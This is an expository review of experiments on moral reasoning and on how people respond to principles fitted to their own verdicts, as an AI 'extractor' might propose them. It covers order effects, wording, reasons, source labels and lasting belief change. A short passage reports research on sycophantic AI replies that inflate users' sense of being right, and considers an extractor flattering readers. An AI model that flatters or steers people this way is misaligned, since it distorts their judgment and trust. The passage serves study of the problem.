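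People can also deny that the principle applies to a case. Horne and colleagues think this could happen when people hold a principle strongly enough, especially when they have expressed it in public, as they often have with political views. The person in the lying example could say that praising the scarf is good manners, not lying. They would then keep the verdict and the wording of the principle, but the principle would cover fewer cases. Researchers who recorded only the wording and the verdict would wrongly count this as an unresolved conflict.

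### Principles that follow the verdicts

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether professional philosophers hold their principles more firmly than non-philosophers. They used the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine is the standard explanation of why it could be right to divert a runaway trolley towards one person but wrong to push someone in front of it. The person who is pushed is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas the harm to the person on the side track is a side effect.

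The order of the two cases affects how people judge them. Those who read the push case first usually condemn pushing, and then tend to rate the switch case about as harshly. Those who read the switch case first tend to accept it but still condemn pushing. The order affected the philosophers in the study as much as it affected everyone else.

At the end, the researchers asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Schwitzgebel reports in a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), that 62% of the philosophers who had read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine by answering "worse", compared with 46% of those who had read the push case first.

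The gap was larger when the researchers also varied the order of a pair of cases about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. When both orders encouraged philosophers to judge the paired cases differently, 70% endorsed double effect, compared with 28% when both orders encouraged them to judge the cases alike. Among those with a PhD in philosophy who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. They had all read the same cases by then, and most would have known the doctrine for years.

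Non-philosophers' answers to the question about double effect did not depend on the order in which they had read the cases. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them saw no connection between the abstract question and stories they had read much earlier. If so, philosophical training made people's principles less stable in this experiment, because it helped them see which principle fit their verdicts.

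Schwitzgebel concludes that some philosophers were choosing principles to rationalise verdicts they had reached for other reasons. Jeremy Pierce, a reader of the post, objected that looking for the principle behind one's judgments is how ethics ought to work. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way may be true, but his worry was that the verdicts depended on the order of the cases, which the philosophers themselves would not have accepted as a reason for them.

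That reply applies equally to induced principles. An extractor fits whatever verdicts it receives, including any that would have been different had the cases appeared in another order. The same person could therefore receive either of two principles, depending on which case came first, and sincerely accept either one.

How much the order of cases affects principles is uncertain, however, because the researchers' own replication did not find the effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, surveyed 497 philosophers and 921 other people with graduate degrees. Order again changed the verdicts, with people rating the push and switch cases the same 45% of the time when the push case came first and 24% when it came second. But 59% of the philosophers who read the switch case first endorsed double effect, compared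 with 62% of those who read it second, a slight difference opposite to the expected direction. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect in this study could have been about six points in the expected direction, but not the 16 points found in 2012.

Changes to the set-up may explain the difference. In the new survey, questions about a disease and a nuclear accident came between the trolley cases and the principles, and half of the participants were told to reflect carefully. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle the matter. The new survey also left out the moral luck cases, so it did not retest the gap between 70% and 28%. The safest conclusion is that the order of cases reliably changes verdicts and sometimes changes the principles people endorse afterwards.

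The replication did find that the principles people endorsed could depend on which cases they had read. Instead of the push case, half of the participants read a "drop" case, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the trolley's path. Dropping and pushing both use a death as a means, so double effect treats them alike. People still judged pushing more harshly, presumably because it involves physical contact. Among non-philosophers, 60% of those who read the push case endorsed double effect, compared with 50% of those who read the drop case. Some non-philosophers had apparently noticed a big difference between pushing and flipping a switch and used double effect to explain it, even though physical contact is not part of the doctrine. The difference among philosophers was smaller, 63% compared with 57%, and could be due to chance.

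An extractor could make the same mistake. If someone condemns pushing and permits the switch because pushing is violent, the principle "It is wrong to use a person's death as a means" fits both verdicts, and the person may well accept it. Asking about the drop case would show whether they cared about means or about contact.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told the reflection group to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This group spent about twice as long on the trolley cases and was less likely to rate the two alike (39% compared with 54%), but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Order also made as much difference to philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or that they had held a stable opinion about them before the study. So asking people to pause before they judge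 cases may not do much to keep order effects out of an induced principle.

### Verdicts that give way

In the same replication, the order of presentation shifted the average rating on a 1-to-7 scale by a full point for the switch case, half a point for the drop case and only 0.3 points for the push case, which people condemned most strongly. So when two verdicts conflict, the milder one seems to move towards the stronger one.

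Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, warn against reading too much into such results. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell take order effects as evidence that people notice an inconsistency between two verdicts and reason their way out of it, but these experiments never tested whether anyone noticed. Another possible explanation is that the first story draws attention to a particular chain of cause and effect, which people then carry over to the second. Rehren and Blunden also point out that the shift in the 2012 study was only about half a point, and that trolley cases may be a poor guide to everyday morality. These are good reasons not to treat order effects as examples of reflective equilibrium, but people may still resolve conflicts when they can't avoid seeing them.

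In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017) combined two dilemmas into one to make the conflict unavoidable. On one track, flipping a switch would drop a man in front of a runaway boxcar and save five workers. On the other, flipping a different switch would divert a boxcar towards one worker and save three. Some of the 300 participants saw only one of these dilemmas, while the others saw both and had time to flip at most one switch.

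| | Would drop the man | Would divert the boxcar | Would do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the drop dilemma | 41% | Not an option | 59% |
| Saw only the divert dilemma | Not an option | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Saw both | 45% | 18.1% | 37.2% |

Support for diverting fell from 75.5% to 18.1%, but this overstates how many people changed their view of it, because someone who chose to drop the man may still have thought diverting the boxcar was better than doing nothing. The people who clearly turned against diverting are those who chose to do nothing when they could have diverted. Their share was about 13 percentage points higher when people saw both dilemmas, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. In a second experiment, the difference was 22 points when the researchers asked what people would do and about 9 points when they asked what people should do, although the smaller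 difference could be due to chance.

A third experiment asked 330 people for moral ratings instead of a choice. People who saw only one dilemma rated diverting more moral than dropping (6.0 versus 5.0 on a ten-point scale). People who saw both rated dropping slightly more moral, by 0.45 points on a scale from −5 to 5. The reversal is small, and dropping the man saved two more lives, but it suggests that comparing cases can change how people judge them.

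Barak-Corren and colleagues think that people who compare two cases look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state, but double effect, which would justify diverting the boxcar but not dropping the man, is much harder. When earlier researchers asked people to explain why they judged such cases differently, only a small minority clearly appealed to it. On this account, people gave up a verdict because they couldn't find a principle to support it.

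If that is right, an induced principle could have the opposite effect. Suppose someone feels that the white lie is fine and the lie to the dying patient is wrong, but can't say why. Without a principle, they might condemn both lies to be consistent. The right-to-know principle would give them a reason to keep both verdicts. An extractor that is good at finding such principles could help people keep a sound distinction they couldn't explain, or give them a respectable excuse for a bad one. The experiment didn't test either possibility, because the researchers inferred people's principles from their choices and never showed them the principle of double effect in writing.

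People's existing principles may also affect whether their verdicts change. Lombrozo (2009) measured how far 336 people leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, or towards deontology. When she showed contrasting trolley cases side by side, only the consequentialists moderated their verdicts. This may be because treating two cases differently when the same number of people die conflicts with consequentialism but need not conflict with deontology.

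Another reason to give up a verdict is doubt about where it came from. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) followed 137 Princeton students through an introductory moral philosophy course and compared them with 62 students who weren't taking it. At the start and end of the semester, the students gave their views on issues such as eating meat, abortion and the death penalty, and said how much each view rested on intuition and on deliberation.

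The philosophy students' views changed more, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. They also reported relying less on intuition and more on deliberation, and feeling more confident. The more a student's reliance on intuition fell, the more their views tended to change. Increased deliberation predicted greater confidence but not a change of view. Oktar and colleagues suggest that arguments change people's minds mainly by giving them reason to distrust their intuitions.

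The evidence for that mechanism is fairly weak. A one-point fall in reliance on intuition went with only about 0.04 points of extra change, the students were reporting on their own thinking, and they were not randomly assigned to the course. The researchers also had half of the philosophy students reflect each week on how intuition can mislead, with little detectable effect. Still, the mechanism could explain a limitation of induced principles. An extractor fits principles to a person's verdicts, which gives the person no reason to doubt those verdicts. Thinking hard about a principle that fits might just make people more confident in what they already believed.

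### Conflicts that people leave alone

The most recent large study of this kind, *Fallible but improvable* (2026), examined conflicts between people's judgments of different cases and did not include principles. In its main experiment, 1,313 people used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. They gave different answers to the two cases in 62% of the pairs. They then judged all the cases again under one of three conditions. One group saw each case on its own screen, as before. Another saw the two cases in each pair together. The third saw the paired cases together with their original answers and had to say whether those answers were consistent.

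The table shows what happened to the pairs that people had judged inconsistently in the first round.

| Second round | Separate screens | Side by side | Side by side, with own answers and a question about consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency disappeared | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| It shrank but remained | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| It stayed the same | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| It grew | 7% | 7% | 5% |

Some of these pairs must have become consistent by chance, since Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2023) that people often change their verdicts from one occasion to the next for no apparent reason. But chance can't explain the whole improvement, because it would also have made some consistent pairs inconsistent. Even in the group that saw the cases separately, the average inconsistency score for all five pairs fell from 5.1 to 3.7 out of 25. People seem to move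 towards consistency when they judge the cases again, and more of them do when the cases are next to each other.

Showing people their own earlier answers as well as the cases side by side added surprisingly little. Inconsistency scores fell by an average of 48% in the group that saw both and 38% in the group that saw only the cases, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the share of inconsistencies that disappeared was almost identical. People who openly recognised an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, though some of them left it unchanged, and other people became more consistent without ever saying they had been inconsistent.

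Participants who left an inconsistency alone weren't necessarily wrong, because the researchers decided which cases were equivalent and a participant may have seen a difference that mattered. The study shows that people often resolve a conflict, but the published abstract doesn't report which of the two verdicts they changed, so it's unclear how they choose which one to give up.

People may be bad at seeing conflicts in their own judgments. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 814 and 1,623 people, representative of the UK population. In both, people were more likely to recognise an inconsistency in someone else's moral judgments than in their own. According to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), the researchers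 see this as a reason to ask other people to scrutinise our moral views.

An extractor could provide some of that scrutiny by telling the person that the serious-harm principle conflicts with their verdict on the gift. But if its designers reward it only for producing principles that people accept, it gets no reward for pointing out the conflict, and the person may accept the principle without noticing the conflict.

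### Which side would give way to an induced principle

The clearest pattern in these experiments is that people keep the views they feel most strongly about. Hardly anyone will approve of killing a person for their organs, so the principle about saving lives loses support. People feel less strongly about diverting a trolley, and their verdict shifts when they compare it with something worse. If an extractor showed the person in the lying example the principle that lying is always wrong, they would probably reject it and keep their verdicts on the two lies that protect someone from violence. The serious-harm principle conflicts only with their verdict on a white lie about a gift, which they might well change. But this is a guess from separate studies, none of which tested a strong verdict and a mild one against the same principle.

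People could also adjust both the principle and their judgment of the case a little. In their 2016 theory of "deontological coherence", Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell proposed that people reach moral judgments by making their principles, verdicts and beliefs about the facts fit together, and that each can influence the others. Someone might agree with the serious-harm principle slightly less and feel slightly worse about the white lie, without changing their answer to a yes-or-no question about either.

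An induced principle also has support from the person's own verdicts, which the principle about saving lives lacked. In the transplant experiments, people had judged only one case that clearly bore on the principle, and their verdict went against it. Seven of the reader's verdicts support the serious-harm principle. That might make them more willing to treat the eighth as a mistake, especially if the extractor presents the principle as the one behind their judgments.

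On the other hand, an extractor has already tried to fit a principle to every verdict. The verdicts that still conflict with it may be ones that no simple principle can capture, and some may matter a great deal to the person. To find out whether people revise the principle or their verdicts, researchers would need to measure their agreement with the principle and their verdicts on the cases, before and after they saw the conflict. None of these experiments measured both.

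## Experiments on wording, justification and source

How the extractor words a principle can determine whether a person who accepts it has to reconsider a judgment. Someone who permitted the white lie about a gift can still accept "Lying is wrong", because it allows exceptions, but they can't accept "All lying is wrong" without reconsidering. The extractor can also use a loaded word, attach a reason, or introduce the principle as the person's own. No one seems to have tested these choices with induced principles, so the evidence comes from experiments on everyday generalisations, small sums of money and moral advice.

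### Five versions of one principle

The table rewrites the serious-harm principle in five ways. As before, it treats "permissible only to prevent serious harm" as a complete test.

| Version | What changes | What it implies about the eight lies |
|---|---|---|
| "Lying is permissible only to prevent serious harm" | Nothing (the original) | Settles all eight and conflicts with the gift verdict |
| "Lying is wrong" | Logical form | Settles none for certain, because it allows exceptions |
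| "All lying is wrong" | Logical form | Condemns all eight and conflicts with three verdicts: the gift and the two lies that protect someone |
| "Lying is a betrayal, permissible only to prevent serious harm" | Loaded word | Same as the original |
| "Lying is permissible only to prevent serious harm, because people can't live together without trust" | Attached reason | Same as the original |
| "Your principle is that lying is permissible only to prevent serious harm" | Stated source | Same as the original |

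A rewording changes what a principle requires if the two versions differ on at least one possible case. "All lying is wrong" forbids a lie that saves someone from violence, while the original permits it, so a person can sensibly accept one and reject the other. The last three versions permit and forbid the same lies as the original. If people accept them more or less often than the original, they are responding to something other than what the principle permits and forbids.

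That can still be reasonable, because each of the three makes an extra claim. Someone might reject the "betrayal" version because they don't see praising an ugly scarf as a betrayal. The clearest framing effects come from wordings that add no claim. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which people read about the same options described as lives saved or lives lost. A similar pair for lying would be "permissible only to prevent serious harm" and "wrong except to prevent serious harm". If each is read as a complete test, both give the same verdict on every lie, so nobody has a good reason to accept just one of them.

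### Generic and universal principles

"Lying is wrong" is what linguists call a generic, a generalisation that can be true despite exceptions. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, point out that "Snakes are venomous" sounds true even though only about 15% of snake species are venomous. A universal such as "All lying is wrong" is false if even one lie is permissible.

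A person can therefore consistently agree that lying is wrong and permit three of the eight lies, so they have no reason to revise anything. An extractor could get a lot of agreement by writing generics, much as Forer did with vague personality sketches. Generics do have some content, since a person who thinks lying is usually fine would reject this one, but accepting it doesn't commit anyone to a verdict on the gift.

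A "yes" to the universal version can be as hard to interpret, because people often treat universals as if they were generics. Lerner and Leslie describe experiments from 2011 in which Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg asked adults whether generalisations were true. People accepted 78% of universals about a typical feature that most members of a kind have, such as "All tigers have stripes". They still accepted 51% when only a minority have the feature, as in "All lions have manes".

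Ignorance of the exceptions doesn't fully explain these answers. A follow-up also tested whether participants knew that only one sex had the feature. When this test came second, participants accepted the universal and then correctly identified the exception on 40% of trials. People also didn't seem to think that "all" meant "all kinds of". The effect remained even when they were told how many ducks there are in the world, to make it clear that "all ducks" meant every duck.

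Lerner and Leslie's explanation is that people first check whether the generic is true. If it is, they find the universal attractive and search their memory for a counterexample. If they don't find one in time, they accept the universal. This fits an experiment by Meyer, Gelman and Stilwell, in which adults were reasonably good at rejecting "All dogs have four legs" when they could take their time and much worse when told to hurry.

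They argue that people should make the same mistake with moral principles, because it is common when a feature seems to follow from what a thing is. Lying seems wrong because it is lying, but being a car isn't why a car has a radio. They also cite a 2012 study by Van Bavel and colleagues, who asked people to judge, in either moral or practical terms, actions they might take. Moral judgments corresponded more closely than practical ones to people's views on whether everyone should have to do or avoid the action, and people gave those views faster. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that people accept "All lying is wrong" while knowing of a lie they would permit.

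Lerner and Leslie use the argument against philosophers who keep a plausible principle and give up a conflicting verdict. If "All lying is wrong" seems plausible only because "Lying is wrong" is true, its plausibility is no reason to condemn a lie that saves a life. These philosophers could reply that some people still find the universal claim attractive after considering every counterexample. Lerner and Leslie think this remaining attraction probably also comes from the truth of "Lying is wrong", and note that some false generalisations still seem right to people who know they are false.

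An induced principle has a different kind of support, because it fits most of the person's verdicts. Lerner and Leslie would still advise against giving up the gift verdict to keep the serious-harm principle. They say that unless a person has an independent reason to doubt a verdict, the better principle is the one that accommodates more verdicts. In this example, that means amending the serious-harm principle or switching to the right-to-know principle.

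### Loaded and flattering words

Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, changed a single word in a choice about money. Each of 567 people decided whether they or another participant would get 50 cents. The payoffs were always the same, but the options were labelled with one of six words. Some people chose between "steal" and "don't steal", for example, and others between "don't give" and "give".

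| Word in the instructions | Share who let the other person have the money |
|---|---|
| Steal | 29.5% |
| Take | about 15% |
| Demand | about 15% |
| Donate | about 12% |
| Give | about 9% |
| Boost | 5.0% |

The four middle figures follow from the study's regression results. "Steal" was the only word that differed reliably from all the others, and the difference between "take" and "give" could easily be chance. So an extreme word had a large effect, and the effects of milder ones were small or uncertain. Still, about 70% of the people who saw "steal" chose to steal.

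The researchers then asked 221 other people how morally right or wrong it would be to steal, not to steal, to give, and so on. The larger the difference between their ratings of the generous and the selfish option, the more often people in the first study had chosen the generous one. The words therefore seem to have changed what people thought was right as well as what they did, although the ratings and the choices came from different people.

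Some of this may be a reasonable response to what the words mean. "Steal" normally implies that the money belongs to someone else, and participants may have taken the word as a clue about whose 50 cents it was. Similarly, "betrayal" suggests that the other person was relying on the speaker, which is plausible for the dying patient but much less so for the friend with the scarf.

An extractor can also flatter the reader. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who got sycophantic replies from an AI rated themselves about 1.1 points more in the right and about 0.5 points less likely to repair the situation. The first effect was stronger among people with favourable attitudes to AI. But sycophantic replies usually differ from ordinary ones in both their tone and what they say about the user's conduct, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect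 of flattering wording.

Style may matter even without flattery. Aharoni and colleagues had people compare ten pairs of answers to moral questions, one by an undergraduate and one by ChatGPT-4 in each pair. They rated ChatGPT's reasoning as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes these ratings to style. If that is right, people might prefer a polished principle to a clumsily worded one that fits their verdicts better.

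### Advice with and without reasons

Many extractors could easily add an argument to a principle, but two recent experiments on moral advice found that an argument made little difference to whether people agreed.

*Justification optional* (Krügel and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,269 people a dilemma about sacrificing someone, along with advice that supposedly came from either ChatGPT or a human adviser. Only some of the advice included a short justification. People followed advice with and without a justification about equally, whichever adviser they thought it came from. The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way to escape a hard choice, so they may not care much about the argument.

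Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas instead. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. In the third of their three studies, 663 people judged a dilemma on a 100-point scale running from the selfish option to the altruistic one. They then chatted with a language model, read its advice to choose the selfish option, and judged the dilemma again. The advice came in three forms:

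- **Good reasons**, such as what the extra $100 could pay for.
- **No reasons**, only a recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma, to keep the length similar.
- **Absurd reasons**, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

People who got no reasons moved 6.9 points towards the selfish option. Those who got good reasons moved about 10 points, judging by the average for the two groups combined, but the difference was not statistically significant. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice if it "seems good enough", checking it for obvious faults without weighing the argument.

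That conclusion may be slightly too strong. A difference of three points might be real but too small for the study to detect. People could also have thought of the good reasons themselves, since anyone can see why $300 is better than $200, so those who got a bare recommendation may have weighed much the same reasons as everyone else. A less obvious argument, such as one for why patients have a right to know their diagnosis, would be a better test.

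Still, the result suggests that when people accept a principle that comes with an argument, this isn't good evidence that the argument persuaded them. Asking them how good the advice was wouldn't help either. They rated the model as more trustworthy when it gave good reasons than when it gave none, even though the reasons made no reliable difference to their judgments.

The direction of the advice may matter more. In the researchers' second study, with 490 people, selfish advice changed answers by an average of 22 points and altruistic advice by 15. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *Corrupted by Algorithms* that advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, but advice to be honest didn't make them more honest. Perhaps people welcome permission to do what they already want to do. But in the third study, at least, people's first answers were already well towards the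 altruistic end, which left more room to move towards the selfish end. It would be worth testing whether people more readily accept a principle that excuses their white lies than one that condemns them.

### Labels that say who wrote it

Telling people that an AI wrote a moral statement makes them trust the source less, but it seems to have little effect on how much the statement changes their judgments. Landes and colleagues showed 189 people advice written by GPT-4o in their first study. They told some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "Frederick Shields", who supposedly had a PhD in philosophy. People rated Shields as more reliable, but the advice shifted their judgments by about 13 points, and the shift did not differ significantly between the two labels. With so few participants, the study could have missed a ten-point difference.

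Larger studies suggest the same thing. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The message moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and telling people that an AI had written it did not make it less persuasive. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries. They trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still adjusted their moral judgments towards the AI's advice.

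Two studies suggest that the source matters more than this. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people whether they agreed with justifications for moral choices, and to guess whether a person or a GPT-3.5 model had written each one. People agreed less when they thought an AI had written the justification, whether or not they were right. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so people may have guessed that an AI wrote a justification because they already disliked it. When the researchers compared the true sources, people agreed more with the AI's justifications than with the people's in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge.

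The other study, ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026), did vary whether people knew the source of the advice. When they knew, 53% preferred a human's ethical advice to an AI's, compared with 46% when they didn't. Perhaps a label can affect a close choice between two answers but matters less when people read only one. Either way, telling people that an AI wrote a principle probably won't protect them much from its influence.

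The label "your principle" may have more effect, as the experiments on personalised personality sketches suggest. In *The SPOT Effect*, Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides (2017) told people a theory about which of two imaginary alien species preyed on the other, then showed them evidence about it piece by piece. People thought the theory was more likely to be true when the instructions called it theirs than when the instructions credited it to "Alex" or to nobody.

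The effect was small, at 0.23 to 0.34 standard deviations according to Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016). If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is a 56% to 59% chance that a randomly chosen person who read "your theory" rated it higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group did. But the participants' only connection to the theory was the label. A principle that fits seven of a person's eight verdicts gives them a much better reason to think of it as theirs, so the label might have a stronger effect. But people already have views about lying, and these could outweigh a label.

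Calling a principle someone else's can make people more critical of it. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, asked 237 people to solve five logic problems and explain their answers. The researchers later showed participants one of their own answers, with its explanation, as if it were another person's, and told them they had answered differently. About half said afterwards that they had noticed. Of those who hadn't, 56% rejected their own explanation.

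Participants turned down 66% of their own explanations for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right answers, so they weren't just rejecting everything. The swapped answer makes this harder to interpret, because people may have been defending the answer they thought they had given. Even so, the result suggests that people would read a principle more carefully if it were introduced with "Here is a principle that someone proposed" rather than "Here is your principle". That wording would also be more accurate, since the person has yet to decide whether the principle is theirs.

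Labels can also make claims seem more credible. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, people rated invented predictions about themselves as 0.66 points less valid on average when the predictions were attributed to astrology rather than AI. If an extractor introduces a principle as the result of "an analysis of your moral reasoning", some people may trust the analysis more than their own doubts.

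### Ways to check a "yes"

Showing a principle's implications next to it has the best evidence. In the experiments on lions and tigers, people who had just identified the exception in a knowledge test still accepted universals like "All lions have manes" on 19% of trials, compared with 40% when the test came afterwards. But they accepted universals like "All tigers have stripes", whose exceptions the test did not cover, on 90% of trials when the test came first and 70% when it came afterwards. A general reminder that rules have exceptions may therefore do little. The person in the lying example needs to read that this principle would make their white lie about the gift wrong.

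People's own verdicts are a good source of such cases. Lerner and Leslie describe a study by De Neys and colleagues of statements such as "If the ignition key is turned, then the car starts." The more exceptions people considered, the less willing they were to rely on the statement, even when they had thought of the exceptions themselves a month earlier. Giving people plenty of time should also help, since adults were worse at rejecting false universal statements when they were hurried.

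Designers could also write several paraphrases of a principle that imply the same verdicts, and show each person only one. If 80% accept the original and 50% accept "wrong except to prevent serious harm", much of the agreement with the original depends on its wording. Showing one person all the paraphrases would be less informative, because people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Paraphrases mainly measure the effect of wording, and nobody appears to have tested whether they also reduce it.

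The model that works out a principle's implications needs the same check. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to trivial changes, such as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that models also tend to answer "no" more often than "yes" to logically identical moral questions. A designer could ask the model both whether the principle permits a lie and whether it forbids that lie, and discard answers that conflict.

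People can also judge a negated version of the principle, which would show whether they agree with whatever they read. The negation has to be exact. The negation of "All lying is wrong" is "Some lies are permissible", not "All lies are permissible", because someone could reasonably reject both extremes. "Lying is wrong" has no equally clear negation, which is another reason to avoid generics. For the serious-harm principle, the negation would include "Some lies are permissible even though they prevent no serious harm." Anyone who still permits the white lie about the gift should accept that sentence. If they have also just accepted the serious-harm principle, they can then see the contradiction and resolve it.

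## Follow-up studies of how long the effects last

Someone who accepts the serious-harm principle on Monday and withdraws the gift verdict may be back to their old view by Friday. Most of the experiments described so far couldn't detect this, because they ended within minutes. Researchers who contacted the person later could check three outcomes:

- whether they still accept the principle
- whether they apply it to new cases, for example by condemning the woman who lies to her neighbour about the hospital
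- whether they remember their first verdicts correctly, or now believe they condemned the white lie all along

One of these outcomes can occur without another. A person might still say that lying is permissible only to prevent serious harm, but then tell a colleague that his bad haircut looks good. Another might forget the principle but judge white lies more harshly from then on. The evidence on each outcome comes from experiments on other topics, mostly political opinions.

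### Political opinions after a week

In their 2018 study of political attitudes, Strandberg and colleagues tested whether people keep an opinion that they wrongly believe they expressed. On a Swedish university campus, 140 people used a tablet to rate 12 political statements, including one on whether the state should take over schools from local councils. The tablet then showed each person four of their answers, two of which it had secretly moved to the other side of the scale. All participants read each answer aloud and said what it meant, and half also explained why they held that view.

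Everyone rated the same issues again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The researchers revealed the trick only after the last rating. They then repeated the experiment with 232 people.

In both experiments, people accepted about half of the altered answers. The table shows how far their later ratings moved, on a 100-point scale, towards the altered answers they had accepted. The figures are derived from the researchers' combined analysis of the two experiments.

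| What people did with the altered answer | Shift after a few minutes | Shift after about a week |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed it | About 20 points | About 10 points |
| Confirmed it and gave reasons | About 30 points | About 20 points |

A week later, 41% of these ratings in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original answer, compared with 12% and 17% for answers the tablet had not changed.

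The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because people mostly accepted alterations to opinions they were less sure of, and a mild opinion needs only a small shift to cross the midpoint. A fairer comparison also includes the alterations people corrected, since the answers to alter were chosen at random. In that comparison, altered answers had moved 12 or 13 points further than unaltered ones after a few minutes and about 5 to 7 points further after a week, which is still a lot for a single false record that nobody mentioned again.

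The benefit of giving reasons is less certain than it appears from the table. People who had to explain their answers corrected about 55% of the alterations, while those who only confirmed them corrected about 45%. The alterations that the first group accepted may therefore have involved opinions they held less strongly. When all the altered answers are counted, giving reasons added only about 3 points to the first shift, which could be due to chance. Asking for reasons may help some people notice an altered answer but make others more attached to it.

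Asking people "Why do you accept this principle?" could produce both effects. The order of the questions might also matter. In the second experiment, some people spent a long time on an altered answer before correcting it. Their later ratings moved further towards the false answer than those of people who corrected it quickly. Strandberg and colleagues had the impression that the slower people often began to argue for the false answer before correcting it. It would therefore be safer to ask people whether a principle is right before asking them to defend it.

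Defending a view in front of an experimenter may also work as a public commitment that people feel bound to honour. Strandberg and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. They also describe a 1954 experiment in which Irving Janis and Bert King had people argue aloud for a forecast, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. The speakers moved towards the forecast more than a passive control group did, and became more confident, even though they knew the forecast wasn't their own. Someone who writes a paragraph defending the serious-harm principle could become attached to it in the same way.

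### Faces after two weeks

Some effects of false feedback do not last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), 32 people in Singapore chose the more attractive of two faces 20 times and explained half of their choices. The computer swapped the faces in five of the ten rounds with an explanation. About six minutes later, the participants rated every face separately.

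When people had explained their real choice, they rated the chosen face 0.91 standard deviations above the rejected one. After a swap, the gap was only 0.38, so explaining the rejected face as their choice had made people like it more, or like the chosen one less. Twenty-five of the participants rated the faces again online about 16 days later. The gap was then 0.58 without a swap and 0.55 with one, so the effect of the swaps had vanished.

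However, the researchers had told everyone about the swaps at the end of the first session. This could explain the difference between the two results, as suggested in *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* (Sivén, Strandberg and colleagues, 2016), an earlier report of the first Swedish experiment. The change may have faded by itself, or people may have dropped it once they knew about the swaps. The subject matter could also explain some of the difference, since an opinion about schools is tied to other beliefs in a way that a liking for a stranger's face is not. The study also had so few participants that it might have missed a small remaining effect.

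### Judgments about something else

Few of these experiments tested whether a changed answer affects other judgments. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues reversed people's answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions during a Swedish election campaign. They then summarised the altered answers for each person and asked again how that person intended to vote. People detected at most 22% of the reversals. According to Sivén and colleagues, almost half of the participants shifted their voting intention toward the altered answers.

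Rieznik and colleagues used the same method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. The American voters who learned that they were "open-minded" also kept much the same opinion of the candidates. So a false answer sometimes changes a related judgment and sometimes doesn't, even when that judgment is measured on the same day. Hall and colleagues did not contact the Swedish voters again, so nobody knows whether the new intentions lasted until the election.

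An induced principle might spread to other judgments more reliably than views on a few issues do, because it implies a verdict on each case it covers, whereas those views only make one party more attractive. But people have to notice that a case falls under the principle. Horne and colleagues' six-hour result doesn't test this, because in their experiments a case changed people's view of a principle, not the other way round. A useful follow-up would ask about the lie to the neighbour without mentioning the principle first, since people might otherwise condemn the lie just to look consistent.

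### Memory of earlier verdicts

People who misremember their first verdicts may think a principle fits those verdicts better than it does. In *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task* (2015), Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson had people choose between pairs of faces, gave them false feedback that swapped some of their choices, and then tested their memory. According to Sivén and colleagues, people came to believe they had made the choices described in the false feedback.

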